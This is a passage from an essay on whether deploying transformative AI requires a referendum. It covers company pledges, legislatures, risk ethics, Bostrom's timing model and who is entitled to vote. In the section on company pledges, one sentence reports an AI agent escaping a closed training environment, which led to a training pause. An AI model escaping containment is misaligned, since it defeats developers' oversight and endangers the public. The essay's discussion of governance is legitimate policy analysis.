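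Himmelreich makes five objections to participation. Calls for it are poorly grounded because they do not respond to a real demand for legitimation. Participation duplicates the work of existing institutions. It takes a lot of time and money, which leads to injustices of its own. It can be morally short-sighted, since a popular choice may overlook serious wrongs. It is also the wrong remedy for the injustices that prompt calls for it. Himmelreich would instead make the agencies and executive bodies that already carry out public decisions more democratic.

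The objection about cost is weaker against a single referendum than against public involvement in every design decision. The objection about legitimation is persuasive for most uses of AI, since a hospital that buys scheduling software, for example, does not start ruling anyone. But the objection fails for a system that would gradually take over the work of government, because political power is what needs legitimation. The remaining objection, about duplication, is that parliaments and regulators can already do the job. In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) reply to sceptics in general and identify eight arguments against democratising AI that they consider plausible but mistaken.

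The blogger Andy Masley raises a different worry in *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?* He criticises what he calls "homogenizing democracy", in which minorities have to live by the majority's supposed values. The polemic *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, published by Truthdig, is open to this criticism. It cites surveys in which many people dislike AI, and concludes that companies which respected democracy would immediately stop trying to make AI more capable. But disliking a product does not justify taking it away from other adults who want it.

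The best reply is to require a vote only for deployments whose effects people cannot avoid. A majority has little claim to decide whether someone may use a chatbot to write poetry. It has a much stronger claim when the effects reach people who never chose the technology, since on one widely held view everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it.

### Who decides now

At present, the companies largely decide for themselves. In his September 2026 essay, Amodei said that the industry must improve its models more slowly, and he committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, written with Audrey Tang, says that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same pledge within hours. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people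 AI can get* that OpenAI also paused training and testing of its most capable models that September, after an AI agent escaped from a closed training environment.

On 29 September, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page text calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members. President Trump called it "morally binding". Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the agreement is voluntary.

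Both companies went further on 30 November. Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, also reported that the company would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Constantin pointed out that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke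 the rules.

These pledges may well reduce risk, and the delay was probably expensive. But the companies chose the measures and can change them. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build it first. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Either way, Anthropic is making a decision that a referendum would give to the public. In September, Amodei had written that "society must have a say in how this technology is used", which is narrower than a say in whether anyone deploys it. Altman and Brockman went further in principle, writing that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, but they offered no procedure for doing so.

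In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that companies should not regulate themselves, even if their leaders are sincere. Amodei had compared the outside evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf replies that the government requires bank supervision and backs it with large fines. Without such a requirement and penalties, Karpf expects evaluators to end up like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to expose fraud at its client Enron. Landemore and Tang add that a company's rivals have little reason to trust evaluators the company engaged, especially if it also defined the risk thresholds.

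Customers who use a company's products authorise it only on their own behalf, so the company can't cite their use as consent from everyone else. A translator who loses work to a chatbot has not agreed to that loss just because a former client subscribes to the chatbot.

Companies have also asked the public for advice. In 2023, OpenAI funded ten experiments in public input, and Anthropic worked with the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project to have about 1,000 Americans help draft principles for a chatbot. Truthdig is therefore wrong that the companies have never asked for people's opinions. Lazar and Pascal credit the companies for such efforts, but maintain that "democratic inputs are not the same as democratic control", because the company still chooses which questions to ask. In *The Democratization of Global AI Governance and the Role of Tech Companies*, the Stockholm political scientists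 Eva Erman and Markus Furendal similarly accept that companies can strengthen accountability and transparency, but argue that they currently lack the right kind of authority to make global AI governance democratic.

In 2016, Altman told the *New Yorker* that OpenAI had a more ambitious plan to let "wide swaths of the world" elect representatives to a new governance board, because otherwise he would wonder why OpenAI's leaders got to decide what happened to him. OpenAI never created the board. Even if it had, the board's authority would have come from the elections and not from the company, so the premise about companies looks sound.

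### Why legislatures might not be enough

Elected legislatures are the obvious alternative to a referendum. They can hold hearings, amend a proposal and compensate people who would lose from it, and voters can remove members who decide badly. They can also act quickly. Lazar and Pascal mention human cloning to show that societies can refuse a technology. In Britain, Parliament banned reproductive cloning within three weeks of a November 2001 court ruling that existing law did not cover cloned embryos.

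Legislatures have not yet clearly approved or rejected transformative AI, but this does not show that they are incapable of doing so. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 imposes duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, but these are guardrails in Lazar and Pascal's sense. Lotz noted that in the United States, the states have led on regulation. Amodei has proposed a federal law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and limit how quickly AI may improve itself. If Congress passed it after an open debate on whether to permit such systems at all, it would have given the kind of authorisation that Lazar and Pascal ask for.

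One reason to think political institutions incapable is that they are slow. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared them to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. Slowness is a poor argument for a referendum, though, because in most countries the legislature would have to pass a law to hold one.

A better reason to require a popular vote is that elections combine many issues. Suppose 60 of 100 voters oppose releasing a powerful system and 40 support it. One candidate would permit the release and has a popular tax policy, while the other would forbid it and has an unpopular one. If 25 of the system's opponents care more about tax, the first candidate wins by 65 votes to 35 and may claim a mandate for the release, even though most voters oppose it. The economists Timothy Besley and Stephen Coate made this point in *Issue Unbundling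 via Citizens' Initiatives* (2008) and showed how a separate vote can bring policy closer to what the majority wants. But the same problem affects nearly every law, so on its own it would justify a referendum on almost everything.

A stronger reason for a vote applies only if deployment would change who governs. Locke argued that the people delegate lawmaking power to the legislature, so the legislature cannot transfer that power to anyone else. Ireland's Supreme Court applied a similar idea in 1987, when it ruled that the government could not ratify a European treaty that restricted the state's freedom in foreign policy unless voters first amended the constitution. About 70% of voters approved the amendment that May. Lazar and Pascal come close to this position when they write that only "we, the People" can legitimately rethink the institutions of constitutional democracy.

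This is the best defence of the claim that legislation cannot authorise deployment, but it applies to far fewer systems than the argument needs. A system that automated most office work would be transformative without taking power from parliament, and parliament could legitimately permit it, tax it or ban it. The decision would be beyond a legislature's authority only if the system was likely to displace elected government or make its owner too powerful for later governments to control. In that case, being able to vote legislators out would also help little, because the next election might come too late.

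### What a single vote could authorise

Even where legislation falls short, a referendum may not make up for it. Lazar and Pascal expected "many branching paths on the road to AGI", and thought that at many of them, such as the choice of training data, profit would conflict with the public interest. Developers also update a system after release, connect it to new tools and sell it for new purposes. Voters who approved the original system could not supervise these later changes. Lazar and Pascal therefore wanted deep democratic oversight and a publicly funded alternative to private AI, both of which would continue long after any vote.

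The best reply is that a vote can create an authority as well as give permission. Voters might approve deployment on condition that a regulator can inspect the system and withdraw it, and that another vote is held if the developer wants to exceed a stated limit. Constitutions already work this way, with voters approving the framework and legislatures and courts handling what follows. The reply is convincing as long as the regulator keeps enough power to enforce the conditions, but most of the protection would then come from an institution that a legislature could have created without a popular vote.

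The timing of a vote is harder to settle. Lazar and Pascal fear that people will hand over government to AI through many small, sensible delegations. If that happens, no single launch is the moment to ask for consent. Voters asked early would have to judge a forecast, and if the vote came late, public services might already depend on the system. Graubünden's voters could reconsider cars several times because the ban kept the canton from depending on them. A popular vote on AI would probably need a similar ban on deployment until voters agreed, and somebody would have to impose it before the first vote.

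The argument also has a logical gap, because a popular vote could be sufficient to authorise deployment without being necessary. Landemore and Tang, for instance, would rather use a global citizens' assembly. Anyone who thinks a referendum is strictly necessary has to explain why such alternatives would fail.

### What legitimate global governance requires

A referendum in one country could at most give that country's consent, although the system might affect people everywhere. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Political Legitimacy of Global Governance* (2024), Erman and Furendal try to work out what legitimacy would require at the global level. They object that discussions of AI governance often focus on outcomes. They accept that outcomes matter, but argue that good governance also needs legitimate procedures.

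*The Democratic Challenges Facing the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reasons that because AI affects everyone, its development and deployment should arguably be under democratic control. It then asks what people should control, who should have a say and how, and *Global governance of artificial intelligence and the question of political legitimacy* (2026) returns to these questions. The papers argue that the answers depend on why democracy is valuable. If it matters because it treats people as equals, as Christiano holds, a vote limited to Americans would leave out most of the people with a claim to take part. If it matters mainly because it leads to better decisions, a careful international agreement between governments might do as well as a vote.

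In earlier work on global institutions, Erman also argues that the standard of legitimacy depends on what a body does, so one that makes basic rules needs a stronger democratic foundation than one that only monitors compliance. For AI, this would suggest that the basic rule on deployment needs broad public authorisation, while specialists can test individual models. It does not settle whether that authorisation should come from a referendum.

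### Earlier demands for a vote on war and nuclear arms

In the 1930s, campaigners made a similar argument about war. Louis Ludlow, a Democratic congressman from Indiana, proposed a constitutional amendment under which a declaration of war by Congress would take effect only if a majority of voters confirmed it in a national referendum, except when American territory was invaded. Many Americans regretted entering the First World War and suspected that bankers and arms makers had pushed the country into it. Ludlow's supporters thought that the people who would have to fight should decide whether to go to war.

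In December 1937, Japanese aircraft sank the American gunboat *Panay* in China, and within days Ludlow had enough signatures to force a vote on bringing his proposal to the floor. President Roosevelt warned the Speaker that the amendment would "cripple any President" in conducting foreign relations. On 10 January 1938, the House voted 209 to 188 not to take it up. A Gallup poll that month found 68% of Americans in favour, so representatives had refused to share the power to declare war even though most of the public apparently wanted them to. Roosevelt's objection was reasonable for war, where an enemy can exploit a delay. It applies to AI only if rival countries would gain a comparable advantage while voters decided.

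Swiss voters once declined to require a popular vote on acquiring nuclear weapons. In 1958, their government declared that the army should have nuclear weapons if it needed them to defend the country. Opponents collected signatures for a constitutional ban, which about 65% of voters rejected on 1 April 1962. A second initiative, from the Social Democrats, would have left the weapons legal but required a popular vote before the army acquired any. About 62% of voters rejected it on 26 May 1963.

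The second result is awkward for the view that only a popular vote can authorise a grave and possibly irreversible step. Voters considered that principle for weapons that could have destroyed the country, and chose to leave the decision to their representatives. Women could not yet vote nationally, and a 1963 choice about nuclear arms does not bind anyone on AI. But if the people have the authority to decide, they presumably also have the authority to delegate. The Swiss government later gave up the option of acquiring nuclear weapons by joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it signed in 1969 and ratified in 1977 without a popular vote.

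## Why approving and forbidding are not symmetrical

The argument for a compulsory vote assumes that a majority may answer either way, but the two answers affect the losing side differently. If most voters forbid a dangerous system, the minority goes without something it wanted, whereas if most voters approve it, the minority has to bear a risk that it refused.

A thought experiment published online takes this to an extreme. Experts know how to build superintelligence and are certain of the odds. There is a 90% chance that it will cure every disease, let people live as long as they want and make everyone wealthier than the richest person alive today, and a 10% chance that it will kill every human being. The whole world votes on whether the experts should build it. A majority is required, and 51% vote yes.

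The 10% figure is fictional but not outlandish. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Their median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%, although humanity could survive some of those outcomes. Voters in a real referendum would have no agreed odds. Sven Ove Hansson points out in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* that, for a non-expert, the possibility that the experts are wrong may be a dominant part of the risk. The thought experiment removes that doubt, so a yes vote is easier to defend there than it would be in practice.

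### Whether 51% could accept the risk for everyone

A patient who agrees to a dangerous operation gives up their claim not to be cut open by the surgeon. The patient cannot give up that claim for the person in the next bed, and the other patients on the ward cannot do it by voting. If nobody can accept a lethal risk for someone else, it is hard to see how 51% of people could gain that power by adding their votes together. As in Simmons's argument about consent, the other 49% would keep their claims. Requiring a larger majority would reduce the number of dissenters without weakening any one dissenter's claim.

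Democracies have nevertheless claimed a power of this kind in wartime. In October 1916, the Australian government asked voters to let it send conscripts to fight overseas. Women and older men could vote, so many people had a say in a danger they would not face. About 51.6% voted no, as did about 53.8% in a second vote in December 1917. Britain had already introduced conscription by Act of Parliament. Roughly one in eight of the men who served in its forces during the war died, which is close to the odds in the thought experiment.

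Conscription is therefore the most awkward precedent for anyone who thinks no majority may impose a serious risk of death. Its defenders usually argue that the enemy threatens everyone, including those who refuse to fight. Supporters of superintelligence could say the same about disease and old age. But many people think conscription is wrong even in a just war, and the British law at least let conscientious objectors apply for exemption.

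### Why a veto for everyone exposed goes too far

The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson used a case of Russian roulette to ask what is wrong with imposing a risk that never results in harm. In Smith's (2024) version, from *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, one person puts a bullet into a revolver, spins the cylinder, aims at a sleeping man's head and pulls the trigger. The gun does not fire and the man never finds out. He has suffered no injury or fear, but most people would say that the shooter violated his rights and that a bystander would have been justified in using force to prevent it. A natural explanation is that people have a right not to have others expose them to a risk of harm.

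If that right were absolute, it would rule out most ordinary activities. Smith gives the example of making toast, which carries a tiny risk of starting a fire that kills a neighbour. Hansson makes the same point about driving in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007). If exposing people to risk required everyone's actual consent, any resident could forbid everyone else to drive in the town, and citizens would block one another until nobody could do anything. Madeleine Hayenhjelm and Jonathan Wolff, in a 2012 survey of the philosophical literature, called this "the problem of paralysis". The objection to the 51% therefore needs a limit, because otherwise a single dissenter could also veto a railway or a new vaccine.

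David McCarthy avoids paralysis by allowing good reasons to outweigh the right. Someone who suddenly falls ill may take a life-saving drug from another person's stockpile without asking, even though this infringes the owner's rights. Smith objects that McCarthy would have to let a wish for toast outweigh a neighbour's right, which makes the right very weak. That objection has less force for superintelligence, because curing all disease is not a trivial reason. On McCarthy's view, the dissenters would have a real claim against deployment, and the dispute would be about whether the benefits were large enough to override it.

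### Possible limits on what a majority may impose

The simplest limit would be a maximum probability of harm, but Smith describes two difficulties with it. Someone could play Russian roulette with a revolver picked at random from 100,000, only one of which is loaded. The risk might be below any threshold that permits ordinary activities, but the act would still be wrong. A threshold also rewards people for spreading a risk. A man who tips a chemical into a pond might expose one neighbour to a one-in-a-thousand chance of harm. If he tips it into a river, he might expose a million people to a one-in-a-million chance each. The threshold could forbid using the pond but permit using the river, where the chance that somebody comes to harm is nearly two in three. Holm's *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* (2016) concludes that the paralysis problem seems fatal to the right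 unless someone can give an adequate account of the threshold.

The exact threshold matters little in the 90/10 case, because a 10% chance of death is not far below the one in six of Russian roulette. The oral polio vaccine causes paralysis roughly once in every 2.7 million first doses, occasionally in an unvaccinated person who caught the weakened virus from someone vaccinated. Governments accepted that risk because polio was far worse. The risk in the thought experiment is about 270,000 times larger.

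The threshold would matter if developers brought the risk down to, say, one in 100,000. Smith's solution may help there, because it depends on how abnormal a harm would be as well as how probable it is. If a toaster kills the neighbour, investigators will look for a fault, whereas a loaded chamber is as normal a result of spinning the cylinder as an empty one. A developer would then have to show that a catastrophe is improbable and that it could happen only if something that normally works had failed. Nobody can show the second about a system whose behaviour they do not understand.

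Another possible limit concerns who benefits. If only total benefits mattered, a large enough gain for one person could justify any loss to another. *Risk Ethics* treats this as a general defect of utilitarian theory. Hansson proposes instead that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable if the exposure is part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. For example, drivers endanger one another, but each also benefits from being able to drive.

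Hansson's test counts less strongly against the gamble than it first appears to. The thought experiment promises health and wealth to everyone, including people who voted no, and most of them could expect to live longer if the system went ahead. In a real deployment, however, the owners might keep much of the gain. People also disagree about whether a person's prospects beforehand are what count. In *The Luckless and the Doomed* (2018), Holm defends the view that people who impose risks may have to justify them to those who actually suffer the harm. The gamble looks much worse by that standard, because if it failed, no one would survive whose gains could be set against the deaths. But, as Holm recognises, the same standard seems to prohibit many useful activities that occasionally kill someone.

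Compensation often makes risky but beneficial activities acceptable. Endörfer argues that compensating victims is likely to be an important part of any compromise between banning highly beneficial activities and letting them harm people freely. A chemical company can pay the families of people it kills, and the prospect of paying gives it a reason to be careful. After human extinction, nobody would be left to receive compensation or order it.

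The remaining limit is the chance to opt out. *The Limits of Legitimation* (Vobruba, 2006) argues that majority rule works only if outvoted minorities accept decisions rather than leave the group. Being able to leave also protects minorities, since a majority that goes too far may lose them. Nobody could escape the effects of a system that might kill everyone the way a country can leave the European Union, and no tribunal could exempt a conscientious objector from them.

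A bare majority may have the right to impose small risks that come with shared benefits, as parliaments do when they set a speed limit. The case for letting a majority impose a 10% risk of death is very weak, because the risk is large and dissenters could neither escape it nor receive compensation.

### The lives that refusal would cost

Supporters of deployment can reply that a vote against it would also cause deaths. About 62 million people die each year, and in the thought experiment, deployment has a good chance of saving most of them. A woman with terminal cancer might reasonably ask why healthy voters should be able to keep a cure from her.

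Her complaint is serious, but it differs from the dissenters'. She is free to take a dangerous medicine herself, but she could not demand one that had a 10% chance of killing the family next door. Most people think killing someone is harder to justify than failing to save someone, and deployment would risk killing people. Still, that distinction cannot justify refusing deployment no matter how many people would die without it. With a world population of 8.2 billion, a 10% chance of extinction amounts to 820 million expected deaths. At 62 million deaths a year, that many people would die under a ban in just over 13 years. If superintelligence would end all death, a permanent ban would eventually lead to more deaths than the gamble.

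A ban does not have to be permanent, however, and voters could refuse now and decide again when the system is safer. Suppose a year of safety research would reduce the risk from 10% to 9%. Waiting would mean 62 million deaths during the year, followed by a 9% chance of losing the remaining 8.14 billion people. That comes to about 794 million expected deaths, or 26 million fewer than with immediate deployment. If the risk fell only to 9.5%, waiting would lead to about 15 million more expected deaths than immediate deployment.

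Each year 62 million people die, or 0.76% of the population, so a year's delay is worthwhile for people now alive if it lowers the risk of catastrophe by more than about 0.76 percentage points. The exact break-even figure is nearer 0.69, because one in ten of those who died during the year would have died in the catastrophe anyway. Both figures assume that successful deployment would end all death at once, which favors deploying immediately. If it only halved the number of deaths, a reduction of about 0.38 points would be enough.

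### Bostrom's calculations on timing

The most detailed case for accepting a high risk is *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026), which considers only the interests of people already alive. Bostrom says that developing superintelligence is more like having a risky operation for severe heart disease than like playing Russian roulette, because the patient will die anyway without treatment.

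His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. He assumes that people would live another 40 years on average without it, and about 1,400 years if it succeeded, because their risk of dying would stay at the level of a healthy 20-year-old. If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true whenever *x* is below about 97%. This threshold depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If success extended the average remaining life only from 40 years to 60, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

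Bostrom then lets the risk fall over time as safety research progresses. According to the tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, if the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth of its value each year, people now alive should wait about eight months. If it starts at 50%, they should wait 9.4 years. If it starts at 5%, they should launch at once unless safety research is progressing very rapidly. Long delays make sense in the model only when the risk is very high and progress is neither too slow to help nor so fast that a short delay is enough.

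Bostrom's formula implies that waiting is worthwhile as long as the risk of killing everyone at launch is greater than (*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*), where *m*₀ is the annual death rate before launch, *m*₁ is the rate after a successful launch and *r* is the rate at which safety research reduces the risk. With his figures and a yearly reduction of a tenth, the best policy would be to launch once the risk had fallen to about 19%. Starting at 50% instead of 20% would lengthen the wait but not change the risk at launch.

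That result depends heavily on the death rate. The model treats a remaining life expectancy of 40 years as a constant death rate of 2.5% a year, about three times the real rate of 0.76%, which is lower because much of the world's population is young. The model therefore exaggerates how many people would die during a short delay. With the real rate in the same formula, the launch should wait until the risk has fallen to about 6%. In the 90/10 case, this means waiting nearly five years, or slightly less if we account for the population ageing, whereas under Bostrom's assumptions it is best to launch immediately.

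Bostrom also considers the period after developers have built a system capable of superintelligence but before they release it widely. He expects safety research to advance fastest then, because researchers can finally examine the system itself. In one scenario for this period, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months, then more slowly. Under these assumptions, the best pause is 1.3 years if the initial risk is 20%. He sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". His argument supports a temporary ban on deployment much more than a ban on development.

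Even if the calculations are right, they do not show that a majority could authorise the launch. Life expectancy is an average, and Bostrom notes that the probability of doom in his model can also be read as the expected share of people who die. By that measure, a launch certain to kill 96% of people and give the rest 1,400 years would be an improvement, because the average would be 56 years instead of 40. Hardly anybody would say that the 4% had a right to go ahead with the launch. The comparison with surgery also counts against a majority vote, since doctors may not operate on a competent adult who refuses, even when the operation would probably prolong their life.

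Bostrom accepts that people's interests conflict. People who are old, sick or poor have less to lose, so they should generally prefer an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable. He thinks that giving priority to the worst off would shorten the best delay further, which is a fair challenge to the assumption that caution is always humane. But he recognises that people may not vote according to these interests, because they disagree about the risk or care about their grandchildren. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom, who is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65, calls the accelerationist position abhorrent in present circumstances.

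### What the calculation leaves out

The largest omission from Bostrom's analysis is future generations. He deliberately leaves them out and warns that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. A year's delay might deprive 62 million living people of their chance at a much longer life. People born in later centuries would lose little from that delay because they could still enjoy the benefits, but extinction would prevent all of them from existing.

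If only humanity's survival mattered, a year's delay would be worthwhile whenever it reduced the risk from AI by more than the chance of something else destroying humanity that year. If that chance were one in a thousand, a reduction of about 0.1 percentage points would be enough, compared with 0.76 percentage points for people now alive. In a 2003 paper, Bostrom himself argued that even very long delays could be best from this point of view. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* supports less caution. It finds that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, because waiting is also dangerous, but that selfish actors should be willing to accept more risk.

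Some philosophers think we do not owe it to merely possible people to bring them into existence. On that view, the gap between these figures matters less. Anyone who gives future people even modest weight should want a longer delay than one based only on the figures for living people. Whether somebody could vote on behalf of future people is a separate question about who belongs to the electorate.

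### Answers that voters can reconsider

Voters who reject a proposal can usually approve it later, but they may be unable to reverse an approval. Australia's government held a second conscription vote fourteen months after losing the first, and electorates have sometimes reversed earlier decisions on technology. Extinction is the extreme case of an irreversible outcome, but a developer also cannot recall copies of a model it has published for anyone to download.

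Many approvals are easy to reverse. For example, voters who let hospitals try an AI system for two years can end the trial, as long as the hospitals keep enough trained staff to manage without it. The asymmetry therefore depends on the system and the terms of its release.

The option to vote again also puts opponents at a disadvantage, because they have to win every vote to prevent an irreversible deployment. If a vote were held each year and each had an independent 20% chance of producing a yes, the chance of at least one yes within ten years would be 89%. Allowing a new vote only after a fixed interval, or after new evidence of safety, would reduce this problem.

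### The value of waiting for information

Economists call the advantage of keeping a choice open "quasi-option value", which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied decisions such as whether to develop a wilderness whose future value is uncertain. They showed that a decision-maker who expects to learn more should be slower to develop the land than one who ignores that possibility, even if neither is averse to risk.

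The same reasoning applies to an AI system that developers could release now or in a later period. Suppose the system would bring a benefit of 10 in each period if it is safe, but has a 10% chance of a hidden fault that would cause a loss of 150 in the second period instead of the benefit. Developers cannot withdraw the system once they release it.

An immediate release would bring 10 in the first period. In the second, the chance that the system is safe would add 9 on average and the chance of the fault would subtract 15, so the expected total is 4. Never releasing the system is worth 0, so a simple cost-benefit test would approve the release. But suppose that researchers can discover during the first period whether the fault exists. If voters wait for the result and release the system only if it is safe, they lose the first benefit of 10 but avoid the expected loss of 15. The expected value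 of waiting is therefore 9, more than twice that of releasing the system immediately.

This result depends on both irreversibility and learning. If developers could withdraw the system as soon as they found the fault, an immediate release would be worth 19 and there would be no reason to wait. If nobody learned anything in the first period, a release in the second would have an expected value of −6, so voters would refuse it and waiting would be worth nothing. A moratorium that also stopped the research needed to find the fault would lose most of its justification.

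Delay can also cause irreversible losses. The OECD's guidance notes that benefits as well as costs may be impossible to recover. People who die during a moratorium will not benefit from a later vote, and a less careful country might release its own system first. In the example, immediate release would be better if delay caused a permanent loss of more than 5. The theory supports waiting only when the expected value of the knowledge gained exceeds the permanent loss from delay.

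Bostrom adds that a short pause might become permanent without anyone choosing that. He compares it to a swimmer who means to enter cold water but keeps putting it off. The people in charge might always be young and healthy enough to prefer another delay, because others with the same preference would replace them as they grew old. He considers this unlikely while several developers are competing, but more of a danger under a single international body with wide discretion over timing. Voters who approved a moratorium could guard against this by fixing the date of the next vote and requiring the government to pay for safety research in the meantime.

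## Who is entitled to vote

Whoever calls a vote on AI must decide who may take part, and that choice can determine the result. In 2016, Parliament excluded most citizens of other European Union countries living in Britain from the referendum on leaving the Union, although the outcome would change their right to live there. Roughly three million of them, including children, were living in the country, and Leave won by about 1.27 million votes. Two years earlier, citizens of other EU countries living in Scotland had been able to vote in its independence referendum, as had 16- and 17-year-olds.

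### The boundary problem

A vote cannot settle who is entitled to vote, because somebody would first have to decide who may take part in it. Choosing those voters by another vote raises the same question, and Miller (2020), in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem*, warns of an infinite regress. Shapiro and Hacker-Cordón (2009) point out in *Outer edges and inner edges* that majority rule works only once somebody has answered the question "majority of whom?" The political theorist Frederick Whelan named this difficulty the "boundary problem" in 1983. Robert Dahl had complained in 1970 that nearly all the great philosophers of democracy had neglected it.

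*The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory* (Arrhenius, 2004) gives Northern Ireland as an example. A unionist would accept a decision by the people of the United Kingdom, an Irish nationalist would consider that electorate arbitrary, and both could be sincere democrats. The British and Irish governments avoided the choice in May 1998 by holding separate votes on the Good Friday peace agreement in Northern Ireland and the Republic of Ireland on the same day. Voters in both places approved it.

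Whelan concluded that democratic theory has no answer to the problem. The economist Joseph Schumpeter was content to let every society define its own electorate, however narrowly. Dahl objected that Britain would then have been a democracy at the end of the eighteenth century, when only one adult in twenty could vote. Song (2012), in *The boundary problem in democratic theory*, adds that democracy rests on values, above all equality, and that we can ask which electorate serves those values best. Arrhenius similarly separates democracy as an ideal from democracy as a method of deciding, and the ideal might identify who should vote even though a method of counting votes cannot.

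A vote cannot settle who is entitled to vote, because that vote would need an electorate of its own. People can still disagree about who should be included. In practice, a parliament would probably define the electorate in the law that called the referendum, so politicians would make this first decision even if the referendum was meant to take the decision on AI away from them.

### Existing citizens

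Most referendum laws give the vote to a state's adult citizens, and sometimes to long-term residents. Song defends this electorate on democratic grounds. Song argues that states protect the rights and provide the resources that people need to take part in politics as equals. People who expect to keep governing themselves together also have a reason to listen to one another and make concessions, because they will want others to do the same later. If the electorate changed with every issue, its members could not expect to keep governing together.

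This argument suits a parliament, which handles thousands of questions, better than a single vote on transformative AI. If American voters approved a system that put a call-centre worker in Manila out of a job, the worker could not make up for that loss at the next American election.

Arrhenius shows how badly the citizens-only rule can work when the harm falls abroad. He imagines that the US government wants to resume atmospheric nuclear tests and lets its citizens choose between a site in Nevada, where the fallout would kill Americans, and one near the border, where the wind would carry it into Mexico. A large majority chooses the border. If citizenship alone determines who should have a say, there is nothing undemocratic about this vote.

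Electorates based on territory may once have been easier to justify. Robert Goodin argues in *Studies on the boundary problem in democratic theory* (Bowman, 2022), a collection of working papers, that people used to interact mainly with those who lived nearby. An electorate of neighbours therefore included most of the people a decision would affect. Globalisation has weakened that connection, and AI could weaken it further, since a company can launch a new model in a hundred countries on the same day.

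### Everyone whose interests are at stake

The all-affected principle, which gives a say to everyone whose interests a decision affects, is much older than modern democracy. Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle*, quotes part of a Latin maxim from Roman law that what touches everyone must be approved by everyone. Dahl thought the principle was very likely the best general principle of inclusion anyone would find, though he was uneasy about its implications.

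Goodin pointed out in 2007 that limiting the vote to people a decision actually affects would be circular, because who is affected can depend on the result. Suppose a country votes on whether to release a powerful model. Foreigners would have a claim to vote only if the country approved the release, since a rejection would leave their lives as they were. Nobody could draw up the list of voters until the votes had been counted. Goodin's solution was to include everyone whom any possible outcome might affect, which may mean letting everyone in the world vote on everything.

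Goodin's conclusion that virtually everyone in the world should have a vote seems absurd for most decisions, but it is easier to accept for deploying transformative AI than for almost any other. Arrhenius observes that Icelanders have no business voting on the school curriculum in Waco, Texas, but that the teachers' hair spray would be their business if it damaged the ozone layer. Transformative AI is more like the hair spray, because its effects could reach people everywhere, whatever their own countries decided.

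Miller denies that having a stake in a decision entitles someone to a vote on it. Job candidates have a large stake in the selection committee's decision, but nobody thinks they should sit on the committee. They can demand only that it consider their interests fairly. The example is persuasive because the committee is supposed to be impartial. American voters deciding on an American company's system would not be impartial, because they would share in the tax revenue and any military advantage, while many of the job losses might fall on people abroad who had no vote.

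Miller also points out that giving an excluded group the vote may achieve nothing if the existing majority outvotes it. In a world vote on AI, the people of the deploying country would be the minority, so foreign voters could ignore their interests.

### Everyone subject to the rule

The all-subjected principle gives a vote only to people who must obey the decision. It explains why excluding women from the vote was wrong, since women had to obey laws they had no part in making. It also seems to keep the electorate close to its present size, because governments mostly make laws for their own territory.

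Arash Abizadeh argued in 2008 that a state owes foreigners as well as citizens a democratic justification for its border laws, because those laws threaten force against both groups. Goodin later added that many states claim the power to punish terrorism and drug trafficking wherever they occur. Miller replies that such remote threats do not count. In his view, subjection matters when laws shape a person's life by opening some options and closing others, and few people abroad live under American drug law in that sense. He thinks states that legislate too widely should usually stop doing so instead of giving foreigners a vote.

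The all-subjected principle could, oddly, give a foreign AI company a stronger claim to vote than the people whose lives its product would change. A national law that permitted a release would not order foreigners to do anything, so it would not entitle them to vote, even if the system destroyed their livelihoods. But a prohibition that a country enforced on foreign developers would subject them to its rule, and so might entitle them to vote.

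The result is more sensible if the system would give its owner power over other countries. People who had to obey whoever controlled a superintelligence would be directly subject to that power. But the principle does not adequately cover systems that harm people abroad without ruling them, and many transformative systems could do this.

Miller's own approach could reduce the conflict. He says a democracy must settle who votes, where the decision applies and which issues it covers. If a decision affects people who have no vote, a country can either give them one or restrict where the decision applies. A country could fairly decide alone to put self-driving taxis on its own streets because the decision would apply only there, but that argument would not cover a model whose effects it could not keep within its borders.

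### Votes weighted by stake

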